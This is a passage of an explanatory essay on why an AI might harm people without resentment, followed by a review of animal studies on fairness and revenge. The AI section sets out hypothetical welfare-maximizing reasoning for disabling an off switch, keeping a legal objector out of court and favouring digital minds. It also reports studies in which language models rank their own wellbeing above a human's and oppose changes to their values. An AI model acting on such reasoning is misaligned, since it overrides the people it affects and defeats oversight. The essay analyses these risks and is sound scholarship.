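All of this assumes that the character accounts for most of what the model does, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how far that is true. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the message from just before the result, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The assistant's preferences had influenced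 the model even while it was writing the user's words, but Marks and colleagues don't think such findings settle the matter.

They also expect that much longer reinforcement learning could teach models goals that don't come from any human character. For example, human writing might have much less influence on an AI trained mainly by trial and error to run hundreds of factories. Such an AI would be less likely to learn resentment from people, but also less likely to learn patience or forgiveness.

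## The case that an AI serving collective welfare could harm people without resentment

An AI could also harm people because it was trying to do good. Suppose it estimates how well each person's life is going, adds up the estimates and chooses whatever makes the total largest. It will then override one person's interests whenever others would gain more in total than she loses, even if it doesn't dislike her and she has done nothing wrong.

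Suppose a reservoir would give 1 unit of welfare to each of 1,000 people but flood one objector's farm, lowering her welfare by 100 units. Total welfare would rise by 1,000 − 100 = 900 units, so the agent builds it. The 100 units already include her distress, and the agent gives her refusal no further weight.

Now suppose she has a one-in-five chance of stopping the project in court. This lowers the project's expected value by 180, which is a fifth of 900. The agent therefore does better by keeping her out of court, as long as doing so harms her and everyone else by less than 180 units in total. It would treat a landslide that threatened the dam the same way. If she dropped the case, the agent would have no reason to act against her. Strawson calls this the objective attitude, in which one can fight a person without quarrelling with her.

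Governments also take land for reservoirs, but they usually pay for it. If welfare could be transferred as easily as money, each of the 1,000 could give the farmer 0.11 units. The farmer would receive 110 and end up 10 ahead, and each of the others would still gain 0.89. But the total would be 900 with or without the transfer, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to arrange it.

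### How the verdict depends on the rule

A worst-off-first rule ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. If everyone starts at 150, the reservoir would leave the farmer at 50, so the rule forbids building it. But if she starts at 500 and her neighbours at 10, the reservoir would leave her at 400 and raise them to 11, so the rule favours building it. The rule therefore doesn't protect a prosperous person who objects.

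Maximizing average welfare can also favor removing people who are badly off. In a group of three people at welfare levels 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7. Removing the third person raises it to 9, although nobody's life has improved. Maximizing total welfare protects her only weakly. Removing her lowers the total from 21 to 18, but if the food and medicine that keep her alive could raise each of the others by 2, the total without her would be 22, and an agent maximizing the total would let her die.

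Even the worst-off-first rule can justify killing her, since the lowest level among the survivors is 9. To avoid this, the rule must still count her after her death, for instance at zero. A rule against killing would also exclude this, without any arithmetic.

| Rule | Build the reservoir? | Remove the third person? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Yes, up by 900 | No, unless her upkeep would do more for others |
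| Highest average | Yes | Yes, from 7 to 9 |
| Worst-off first | Only if it doesn't lower the bottom level | Yes if only survivors count, no if she still counts |
| Certain harms forbidden | Depends on whether flooding her farm is one of them | No |

### Who counts

The verdict also depends on whose welfare is counted. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI systems that have experiences or interests of their own. They start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require people to give it everything. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think people might build such beings, which they call *super-beneficiaries*.

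Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways this could happen. Software can copy itself in moments, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They might think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Their pleasures need not fade with boredom, as human pleasures do. They could also run on little energy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month supports ten digital minds for a year. An agent that added up months of life would compare 120 months for the digital minds with one month for the person.

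Equal treatment alone could harm people. Suppose a government pays 10 million people a basic income of £1,000 a month, and 990 million digital minds become entitled to an equal share of the same fund. Everyone now gets £10 a month. That may be plenty for a digital mind with tiny running costs, but a person can't live on it. If each digital mind also had a vote, people would have too few votes to change the policy.

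Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we shared the world with such beings, simple utilitarianism would require us to hand over all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful." They don't recommend this. Many ethical theories hold that giving away one's own property is generous but not required, and that taking other people's is wrong.

They prefer a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. An AI that already had full control and was sure of its values would still prefer to take the last 0.01%. But it would have a reason to compromise if taking everything carried more than a one-in-10,000 chance of losing everything,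 for example in a war.

The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the essay seems to conflate the claim that a single digital mind could gain more from resources than any human with the claim that a huge number of them could do so together. This distinction doesn't matter to an agent that adds up welfare, but it does to one that puts the worst-off first, because greater numbers don't make any one digital mind worse off. The argument also requires digital minds to have welfare. An AI that wrongly believed they did could starve people by giving resources to machines that can't benefit from them.

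### A benevolent AI that wants humanity to end

Counting only human welfare wouldn't remove the danger. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and understands human minds better than humans do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, because they evolved to deceive themselves. It also concludes, as many people already believe, that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence.

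The conclusion depends largely on the second step. Suppose a life contains 10 units of joy and 6 of suffering. It is worth 4 if they count equally, but −2 if suffering counts double. An agent that wanted more such lives under the first weighting would want fewer under the second.

Metzinger stresses that this is a thought experiment, not a prediction. He allows that the claim about how much people suffer may be false, or that the AI might make it false by improving people's lives. He draws on anti-natalism, whose supporters generally want people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone. But he expects humans to declare war on such an AI at once, and people who fought it would then be obstacles to what it saw as a rescue.

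Whether the AI would respond peacefully depends on what else it values. A painless, unexpected death causes the person who dies no suffering, so an agent that only minimised suffering would not object to it. To hold back, the AI would need some other commitment, such as respect for people's wish to live.

Isaac Asimov explored a similar conflict much earlier. In his story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the machines that manage the world economy quietly remove their opponents from influential jobs, because anyone who might destroy the machines endangers humanity. In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots call this reasoning the "Zeroth Law". It forbids harm to humanity as a whole and ranks above Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. One of the robots then lets the Earth slowly become radioactive so that people will leave and settle the galaxy.

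### How honeybees enforce the colony's interest

Honeybees are a closer example of this impersonal enforcement than any animal that bears grudges. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers destroy these eggs. Biologists call this *worker policing*, and Ratnieks and Visscher provided experimental evidence for it in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989).

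University of Sussex lecture slides describe the experiment. The researchers took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies, then put both kinds in a comb and placed it in a third hive. After an hour, the queen-laid eggs were still there, but many of the worker-laid eggs were gone. The bees that removed them had no dispute with the workers that had laid them, which lived in another hive.

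The usual explanation relies on relatedness, which measures how likely two animals are to share genes through a common ancestor. A worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5 and to her brothers, the queen's sons, 0.25. Her relatedness to a full sister's sons is 0.375, so if the queen had mated only once, she would do better to let her sisters breed. But honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so most of a worker's sisters are half-sisters, and her relatedness to their sons is only 0.125. With ten equally successful fathers, her average relatedness to nephews is 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15, which is lower than the 0.25 for brothers. A worker therefore gains by laying eggs herself and by stopping other workers from laying.

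Workers are very effective at stopping each other from reproducing. According to University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, workers kill 99% of the eggs that other workers lay, and about 99.9% of workers don't even try to lay. Ratnieks and Visscher report that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

On this explanation, policing benefits the colony only because it benefits the workers that do it. A second explanation is that egg-laying workers make the whole colony less productive. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers had given this loss of productivity too little attention, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) also concludes that relatedness doesn't fully explain policing.

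The bees show that an animal society can enforce a common interest very harshly without needing anything like resentment. But they differ from the AI case because a worker that can't breed still passes on copies of her genes through the queen's offspring, while a farmer whose land is flooded may get nothing back.

### Why a large goal gives reasons to resist interference

An AI that wants to raise welfare can use electricity, computers, land and money, just as an AI with almost any other goal can. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such an AI to a chess program that beats its opponent without feeling competitive. The AI would also avoid being switched off, because it couldn't raise welfare once it was off, just as Russell's coffee-fetching robot couldn't fetch coffee if it were switched off.

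A more valuable goal makes this reason stronger. Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals and expects to save 1,000 extra lives a year if it keeps running. A 5% chance that officials will switch it off means an expected loss of 50 lives. By its own calculation, it should disable the switch unless doing so would cause at least 50 other deaths. If it expected to save a million lives, the expected loss would be 50,000.

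The size of a goal matters as well as its value. A robot that has to deliver one coffee by noon has little use for extra resources and no reason to resist being switched off after that. Welfare has no obvious upper limit, because there is always another disease to cure or another life to improve. An agent that tried to maximise it would always have a use for more resources.

### Trust and fixed prohibitions

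One reply is that a far-sighted agent would respect people's rights because trust is valuable. Suppose a hospital AI could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five, a net gain of four lives. If people found out, 1,000 would die because they avoided hospitals. The killing raises expected welfare only if the chance of discovery is below 4 in 1,000. The chance would rarely be that low, especially if the AI faced the same choice every week.

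But this restraint would end once the AI could hide the killing perfectly, or no longer needed people to come to hospital voluntarily. The calculating milk buyer's honesty towards the dairy has the same weakness.

Developers could instead forbid certain harms even when they would increase total welfare. The prohibition has to apply to the AI's own actions, because an AI whose goal is "fewer killings" will kill one person to stop someone else killing five. The prohibition also has to allow some risk, because a ban on any chance of causing death would rule out driving an ambulance. But if it covers only risks above one in a million, an AI could impose a slightly smaller risk on each of ten million people and expect to kill almost ten of them.

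A prohibition can also fail when a higher-ranking rule overrides it, as with Asimov's robots. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can lose out even if nobody violates their rights. For example, an AI that never interfered with anyone's property could still give every new source of energy to digital minds.

### When an AI has reason to accept an off switch

A third reply is that an AI should be unsure what people want, and should therefore let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a particular human, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has three options.

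1. It can act at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot has an incentive to keep its off switch.

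Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human chooses rationally, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human switches it off, the robot learns that the action would have been a mistake.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so *e* has to be below 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

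Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But an AI that became very sure of its own judgement might override every adult in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants.

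The result is harder to apply to an AI that serves everyone, because the robot in the model wants what is best for the person holding the switch. If the farmer held the switch, she would press it to save her farm whether the reservoir was good or bad for the other 1,000 people. The agent could therefore learn nothing about total welfare from her decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for an uninformative decision is never better than the better of the other two options. They mention a second human only as a question for future work.

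Uncertainty makes an AI defer to people only while it also believes they know something it doesn't. Metzinger's AI would fail this condition even more clearly, because it is confident that future people would be better off not existing and believes that evolution has made humans unable to judge whether that is true.

### How language models trade off lives

Researchers have begun to test whether current models have preferences of this kind. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models answer "A" or "B" to say which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated this for many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first one.

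They then looked for a set of scores, or *utilities*, that would predict the choices. This worked better for larger models, whose preferences were more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

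The researchers compared lives by varying the number of people and where they lived. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny these preferences if asked about them directly.

These results are disturbing, but they don't describe an agent that adds up welfare impartially. Such an agent would value an American and a Japanese life equally, and would value 100 lives ten times as much as 10. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fit their data very well. On that curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10.

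Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes to their values, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that they actively resist such changes.

The exchange rates may not be stable enough to count as a model's values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four for one, or twenty-five for one. Mazeika and colleagues had found that rewording or translating the question made little difference, but they had not varied the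 task the model was doing when asked.

A model may also express a preference without working toward it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, and the scores correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate texts from Chinese. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. Other models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, judged pairs of entries.

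When models worked for an outcome they ranked highly, their work beat work done for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. They were able to do better, since work done with a plain instruction to try hard beat work on the same task without it 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no promised outcome.

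This is good evidence that the models don't work harder for the lives they rank higher. It is weaker evidence about a model whose job is to choose between lives, such as one that allocates ambulances, because the ranking could affect its decisions directly, without extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about donations did follow their measured preferences.

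Working in groups can shift these judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the act was, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

Groups of models rated direct harm to one person for the benefit of others as more acceptable than single models did. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. All six models showed the effect, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

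Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Why models shift is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups of models became more impartial between strangers and friends when results from all six models were pooled. But when each model was analyzed separately, none became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less so. Five of the six did become more willing to accept harming someone as a means to an end.

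The models rated imaginary cases, and a model that rates an act acceptable might still refuse to carry it out. But a developer who tested only one copy at a time would miss the change. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest also testing groups and adding a dissenting agent to the discussion, though they haven't tested whether one dissenter would be enough.

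## Whether animals object to unfairness and take revenge

Honeybees destroy their nestmates' eggs without holding anything against the bee that laid them. Animals that know one another individually, such as monkeys, apes and crows, are more likely to feel resentment. Fairness, reciprocity and revenge may not always occur together, and if an animal can have one without the others, an AI could too.

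### Cucumber, grapes and an empty cage

The best-known evidence comes from brown capuchin monkeys. Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, put two capuchins side by side and let each swap tokens for food with an experimenter. Capuchins will usually swap a token for a piece of cucumber, but they much prefer grapes. In each test, the experimenters offered one monkey cucumber and varied what happened beside it. Duncan's *Yerkes study* (2003), Emory University's account of the work, gives the results.

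| Test | What happened next door | Swaps the monkey completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | A partner swapped a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | A partner swapped a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | A partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Food control | A grape went into an empty cage | 55% |

These figures come from five females. In a passage quoted by Decision Science News, Brosnan and de Waal say that males showed no such effect, but that they had too few animals to compare the sexes properly. They concluded that capuchins judge a reward by comparing it with what others get. Brosnan told CBS News that the monkeys "were not happy with me", but later said she couldn't really know what they felt.

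A monkey that refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse. If a grape is worth 3 and cucumber 1, accepting leaves the monkey 2 behind its partner and refusing leaves it 3 behind. A player that followed Fehr and Schmidt's formula would therefore always accept. The monkeys were like responders in the impunity game, where the other player keeps their share even if the responder refuses, and few people refuse. Brosnan and de Waal acknowledged in a 2004 reply to critics that the monkeys couldn't change the division. They said they were looking for an evolutionary forerunner of human inequity aversion, and wanted to know whether the monkeys would at least notice unequal treatment.

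In the last row of the table, the monkeys refused 45% of the time when the grape went into an empty cage, slightly more than the 40% when a partner got it. Perhaps they were disappointed at seeing a grape and not getting it, whether or not another monkey did. The psychologist Clive Wynne raised this objection to the unfairness explanation in 2004, as Fletcher (2008) recounts.

Brosnan and de Waal replied that the averages hid a trend. Refusals became more common over the session when a partner was eating the grapes, and less common when the grapes were only visible. This supports their case, but they found the trend by re-analysing the data after the criticism, and their original, more conservative test had not reached significance.

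A second objection concerned the order of the tests. Some monkeys had already eaten grapes as the partner, so cucumber was worse than what they had received before. According to McGetrick and Range's review *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018), Roma and colleagues showed with other capuchins that eating grapes first can make a monkey less willing to accept cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal rechecked their data and found no difference between monkeys that had received grapes as partners and those that hadn't.

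### Other species

Many researchers have since run similar experiments. The table counts the studies listed in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024).

| Animals | Found inequity aversion | Found it only in part | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins | 2 | 1 (with low-value food) | 2 |
| Chimpanzees | 1 | 2 (males only; females only) | 3 |
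| Macaques | 1 | 1 (with moderate effort) | 1 |
| Marmosets | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crows and ravens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonobos | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Orangutans and gorillas | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Squirrel and owl monkeys | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Parrots | 0 | 1 (unequal effort only) | 2 |

The chimpanzee results are especially hard to interpret. One study found the effect only in males and another only in females, a difference that chance might produce in small samples.

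Dogs are missing from the table because researchers usually test them differently. *A Sense of Injustice*, from Woopets, describes an experiment by Friederike Range and colleagues in which two dogs sat side by side and gave a paw to a human. When only one of them got a treat, the other sometimes stopped cooperating, turned its head away or licked its lips. These reactions almost disappeared when neither dog got a treat.

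Some researchers think that inequity aversion evolved in species that regularly cooperate with non-relatives. Capuchins and chimpanzees do, while orangutans live mostly alone. But Ritov and colleagues point out that this hypothesis includes no threshold for how much cooperation is enough. Gorillas also cooperate with non-relatives but don't protest, which supporters of the hypothesis explain by saying that gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees.

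### Pooling the raw data

Most of these experiments used a handful of animals, so Ritov and colleagues asked for the original records and analysed them together. They obtained usable data from 23 of 30 eligible studies, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They counted it as a refusal when an animal didn't do its task or didn't take the food.

They then labelled every experimental condition by whether it was *unequal* and whether it was *disappointing*. A condition was unequal if a partner got better food, or the same food for less work. It was disappointing if an experimenter handled better food, whoever it was for, or if a partner ate better food from a machine. A condition could therefore be disappointing without being unequal, as when the experimenter put a grape in an empty cage, or held up a grape and then gave both animals cucumber.

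This let them test three predictions. The table gives the odds of a refusal relative to the other conditions, where 1 means no difference. The brackets give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Prediction | Odds of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Animals refuse more when a partner is treated better | 1.29 times (0.97 to 1.72) | Not significant |
| Animals refuse more when better food is on show | 1.67 times (1.11 to 2.60) | Significant |
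| With better food on show, they refuse more if a partner gets it | 1.00 times (0.68 to 1.41) | No effect |

The second result means that an animal that normally refuses 10% of the time would refuse about 16% of the time. The third prediction matters most because it isolates the comparison with a partner. The estimate for it across all species was almost exactly zero.

Ritov and colleagues repeated the analysis for species with reported inequity aversion, for the primates among them, and for chimpanzees and capuchins separately. Inequality had no significant effect in any of these groups. Disappointment had a significant effect in the first two groups. In chimpanzees and in capuchins, its estimated effect was in the same direction but not significant.

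They had planned only the first test in advance. The third test also included only 30 capuchins, from three studies, so the evidence on capuchins is weaker than the total suggests. Their estimated odds ratio was 1.39, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.86 to 2.29, so capuchins may still object when a partner is treated better. Ritov told Neuroscience News, in *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*, that any effect is "very weak and might show up in very specific settings."

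The analysis leaves out all the dog studies, because most count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. It also leaves out tests in which animals choose between two divisions of food or between a fair and an unfair experimenter. Experiments on whole groups or on joint tasks are excluded too. Several of the dog studies and at least one choice test with rats reported inequity aversion. Missing data probably matter less than these exclusions, since only one of the seven studies whose data Ritov and colleagues couldn't obtain had a positive result.

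### Disappointed in the food or in the person

An animal that refuses the worse food could be disappointed in the food, or in the human who could have given it better food and didn't. Jan Engelmann and colleagues separated these explanations in a 2017 experiment with chimpanzees, which always received the worse food. Either a human or a machine handed it out, with or without a partner present. Disappointment in the food alone should have produced the same number of refusals in all four conditions, while an objection to inequality should have produced more when a partner was present. The chimpanzees refused more often when a human handed out the food, whether or not there was a partner. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) found signs of disappointment in the human in monkeys too.

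Disappointment in a person is closer to resentment than inequity aversion is. Strawson's resentment concerns how someone treats me, and I can feel it without knowing what anyone else got. Chimpanzees also seem to distinguish ill will from bad luck. In a 2004 experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, chimpanzees grew impatient and left sooner when a human was unwilling to give them food than when he seemed to be trying and failing.

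### Bonobos and chimpanzees since 2024

Two newer studies reopen the question of whether great apes object to unequal treatment. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first experiment, they kept both foods in view throughout, so the sight of grapes couldn't explain any difference. The bonobos still refused more often when a partner got grapes. When the researchers added data from an older experiment of the same design, the odds of a refusal were 3.25 times as high as under equal treatment. But refusals were rare, with 57 in the new experiment's 1,138 trials.

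Radovanović and colleagues' second experiment repeated Engelmann's comparison of food handed out by humans and by machines. The bonobos refused most when a machine gave a partner the better food, which fits inequity aversion and can't be explained by disappointment in a human. But a partner's presence made no such difference when a human handed out the food, even though a human had also done so in the first experiment. They say they have no plausible explanation. Only three bonobos were tested with the machine, so one unusual animal could have strongly affected the result.

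The other study involved 27 chimpanzees in Texas, living in six groups, who had an hour to swap tokens for food with their whole group around them. According to The Insider's *Chimpanzees take offence at unfairness more sharply when friends are near* (2026), they refused food almost only when they got celery or carrot while the others got grapes or bananas. They hardly ever refused a peanut or a slice of orange, even if the others had something better. They refused more often when a close companion was nearby. Chimpanzees that got better food than the rest didn't turn it down.

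Fanpage's *Chimpanzees do not accept injustices* reports that the researchers also ran controls to check that the animals weren't just reacting to the sight of better food. The effect of companions is harder to explain as disappointment with the food, since a grape looks just as good whoever is nearby. But a chimpanzee may watch its friends more closely, and so notice more often when they get grapes.

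By contrast, bonobos seemed to tolerate inequality better with partners they groomed often, though Radovanović and colleagues warn that this result was unstable. In another experiment, monkeys accepted a less tasty treat than their neighbour's when the unfairness was only occasional, as Petrova reports in *Monkeys ignored isolated cases of unfairness* (2026).

Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) suggest in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups* that our ancestors' expectations of fairness developed from earlier expectations about particular relationships. On this view, a chimpanzee might expect more from a friend than from a stranger without having any general idea of an equal share. This fits an experiment at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where chimpanzees held back more from taking food when it was a close friend's, according to Lee's *Chimpanzees, too,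 take less of their friends' food* (2026).

### Returning favours

The evidence that animals reciprocate is much stronger than the evidence that they object to unfairness. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins reciprocate food sharing, while the results on inequity seem to depend on minor details of the experiment or the animals' housing.

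Vampire bats can starve after two or three nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for one that hasn't. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson kept 20 captive bats from feeding, one at a time, on 48 days over two years, and recorded who fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another predicted how much it gave that bat far better than kinship did. Donors started most of the sharing, so harassment by hungry bats doesn't explain it.

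Great apes return many kinds of help but seldom trade food for food. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) report getting them to do so in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*. An ape could pull one of two strips. One gave a piece of food to both the ape and its partner, and the other gave a piece only to the ape that pulled, so that ape got one piece either way. When apes acted first, they chose the generous option 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had no preference.

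Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos then watched a partner choose twice before taking their own turn. The experimenters had secretly rigged the apparatus so that the partner could make only generous choices or only selfish ones. The apes were generous about 75 to 80% of the time after a generous partner and about 50% of the time after a selfish one. The group average does not show how consistent the adjustment was: it was small, but nearly every ape was less generous to the selfish partner than it had been at the start.

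In a similar game, 20 out of 24 four-year-olds rewarded a generous partner and 22 out of 24 withheld sweets from a selfish one. These results aren't strictly comparable with the apes', because each child made a single choice and saw the partner on video. Still, the apes rewarded generosity about as much as the children did but responded much less to selfishness, even though they lost nothing by withholding food. Benozio and colleagues suggest that the apes expected to gain from rewarding a generous partner but not from punishing a selfish one.

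Benozio and colleagues also describe earlier work by Schmelz and colleagues, in which chimpanzees were more likely to feed a partner that had seemed to take a risk by trusting them. The chimpanzees didn't reward partners they had only seen being kind to others. So they kept track of who had helped them, but showed no sign of helping others because of their reputation, which can make cooperation worthwhile among strangers.

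### Punishing a thief

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees for revenge in an experiment published in 2007. A chimpanzee had food within reach on a sliding table until either another chimpanzee pulled the table away and took the food, or an experimenter moved the food to the other chimpanzee. The chimpanzee that lost the food could then pull a rope that collapsed the table and put the food out of reach.

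The chimpanzees pulled the rope to collapse the table when a partner had stolen their food, but not when the experimenter had moved the food to the partner. In both cases they had lost their food and the partner had it, so the difference must lie in what the partner had done. This is retaliation without inequity aversion or spite. But the chimpanzees lost no food by pulling the rope, so the experiment doesn't show that they would accept a loss to take revenge.

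In the ultimatum game, a player who refuses an unfair offer also loses their own share. In another experiment from 2007, Jensen, Call and Tomasello had chimpanzees play the game. One chimpanzee chose between two ways of dividing ten raisins, and the second could refuse by not pulling the tray within reach. Responders accepted almost any offer above zero, including two raisins when the proposer could have offered five.

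Darby Proctor, Frans de Waal and colleagues reported a more human-like result in 2013. Their proposers chose between a token for an equal split and one that favoured themselves, and they chose the equal split more often when the partner had to cooperate. Jensen and his colleagues replied that the responders accepted every offer. Selfish proposers therefore had nothing to fear, so the equal offers don't show that anyone was enforcing fairness.

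*Neural correlates of economic game playing* raises the possibility that captive animals housed together for decades have worked out how to deal with each other and no longer need to protest unfairness. If so, tests on long-established groups would underestimate how much the animals care about fairness.

Chimpanzees don't seem to punish on behalf of others. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues reported that dominant chimpanzees retaliated when another chimpanzee stole their food but did nothing when it stole from others, even from a relative. Stealing food may not be serious enough to provoke them. Andrews and colleagues list reports of chimpanzees protesting and stepping in when others attack an infant. But protecting an infant isn't the same as punishing its attacker afterwards, so these reports don't show that chimpanzees feel anything like Strawson's indignation.

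### Cleaner fish and the power to hit back

The cleaner wrasse is a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, but would prefer to bite off their protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that how well it treats a client depends on what the client can do about bad treatment.

- Predators could eat the cleaner, and it rarely bites them.
- Clients that range widely can go to another cleaner. They tend to get served first.
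- Clients with small territories often have only one cleaner within reach, and it makes them wait. They can still chase it after a bite, and it then behaves better.

In an aquarium, Bshary and Grutter replaced the clients with plates that carried prawn and fish flakes, which cleaners like less. The cleaners ate the prawn first when the plate did not react, which is the nearest equivalent to a client with no power at all. When eating prawn made the plate move away or chase them, they learned to eat more of the flakes.

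This resembles the milk-buying agent that was honest only while the dairy could stop supplying it, but the fish don't need to calculate anything. They only need to learn from their last few encounters, and an AI could pick up the same habit in training.

Power also affects who punishes. Cleaner fish sometimes work in pairs, and if the female bites a client, the client may leave before the male has finished eating. The male, which is larger, then chases her, and she bites less afterwards. *Social interdependencies*, a review of the roots of morality in animals, describes such punishment as rare. Animals usually respond to an unfair partner by avoiding it and finding another, and punishment is expected mainly where one partner is more powerful.

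### Crows that remember a face

These experiments gave the animals little opportunity to show whether they bear a grudge for months or years, but a study of wild American crows did. John Marzluff and colleagues at the University of Washington wore a caveman mask while they trapped and ringed the birds. People later walked around the same places wearing either that mask or a Dick Cheney mask that the trappers had not worn. Crows loudly scolded anyone wearing the caveman mask and often gathered to mob them, and they were still doing so 2.7 years after the trapping.

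A five-year follow-up found that the hostility also spread to crows that had never been trapped, including young birds that had learned it from their parents. This is a little like how the overworked AI agents' notes changed the views of agents that had not been overworked.

The crows may have been afraid of the mask without resenting it. Mobbing drives off a dangerous animal and teaches other crows to recognise it, and crows also mob owls and hawks. The experiment didn't vary the trapper's apparent intentions, so we can't tell whether the crows would have reacted less to someone who had caught them by accident.

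### Which animals meet the test for resentment

The table applies the four conditions for resentment to the animals that come closest.

| | Perceived wrong | Particular target | Lasting attitude | Loss accepted in order to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins refusing cucumber | Doubtful, may be disappointment | Doubtful | Not shown | No, they lose food but harm nobody |
| Chimpanzees punishing thieves | Probably | Yes | Not shown | Not shown, as revenge cost no food |
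| Clients chasing cleaner fish | They react to a bite, but perhaps not to a wrong | Yes | Not shown | Some effort, repaid by better service |
| Crows mobbing a mask | Doubtful, may be fear | Yes, a face | Yes, for years | Some risk, repaid by driving off a threat |

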